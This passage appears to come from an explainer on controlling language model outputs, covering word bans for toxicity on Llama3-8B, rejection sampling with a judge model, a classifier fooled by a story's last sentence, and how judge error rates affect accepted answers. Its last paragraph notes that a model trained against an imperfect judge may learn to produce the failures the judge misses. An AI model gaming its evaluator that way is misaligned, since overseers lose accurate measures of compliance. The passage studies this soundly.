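The gap is wider for properties of meaning. Ahmed and colleagues banned a list of swear words and slurs to make Llama3-8B less toxic, and checked for unusual ways of splitting a banned word into tokens. They gave the model toxic prompts and measured how often at least one of five completions was toxic according to Perspective API, an automated judge. The rate was 38.3% without control, 32.4% with masking and 28.0% with their method. Fluency hardly changed. Even with the word ban fully enforced, more than a quarter of these prompts still led to toxic text.

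A developer who wants empathetic answers has the same problem. A list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I understand" is easy to turn into an automaton, but a dismissive answer can contain both. A judge model can assess the whole answer, but it can't be turned into a small automaton, so the practical option is rejection sampling. The judge can also be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' story test, the classifier read only the last sentence, and it accepted a story about a sick uncle that ends "He had a wonderful 18 month treatment and I feel much better today."

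When the judge makes mistakes, training affects the share of accepted answers that actually comply, as well as the number of tries needed to get an accepted answer. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of answers that comply and 5% of those that don't. If 4.5% of a model's drafts comply, only 47% of its accepted answers do. If 99.87% of drafts comply, 99.99% of accepted answers do. These figures assume that the judge's error rates stay the same, but a model trained to satisfy that judge may learn to produce the kinds of failure it misses. The developer can estimate true compliance by asking people to rate a sample of the accepted answers, but this doesn't guarantee that every answer complies.
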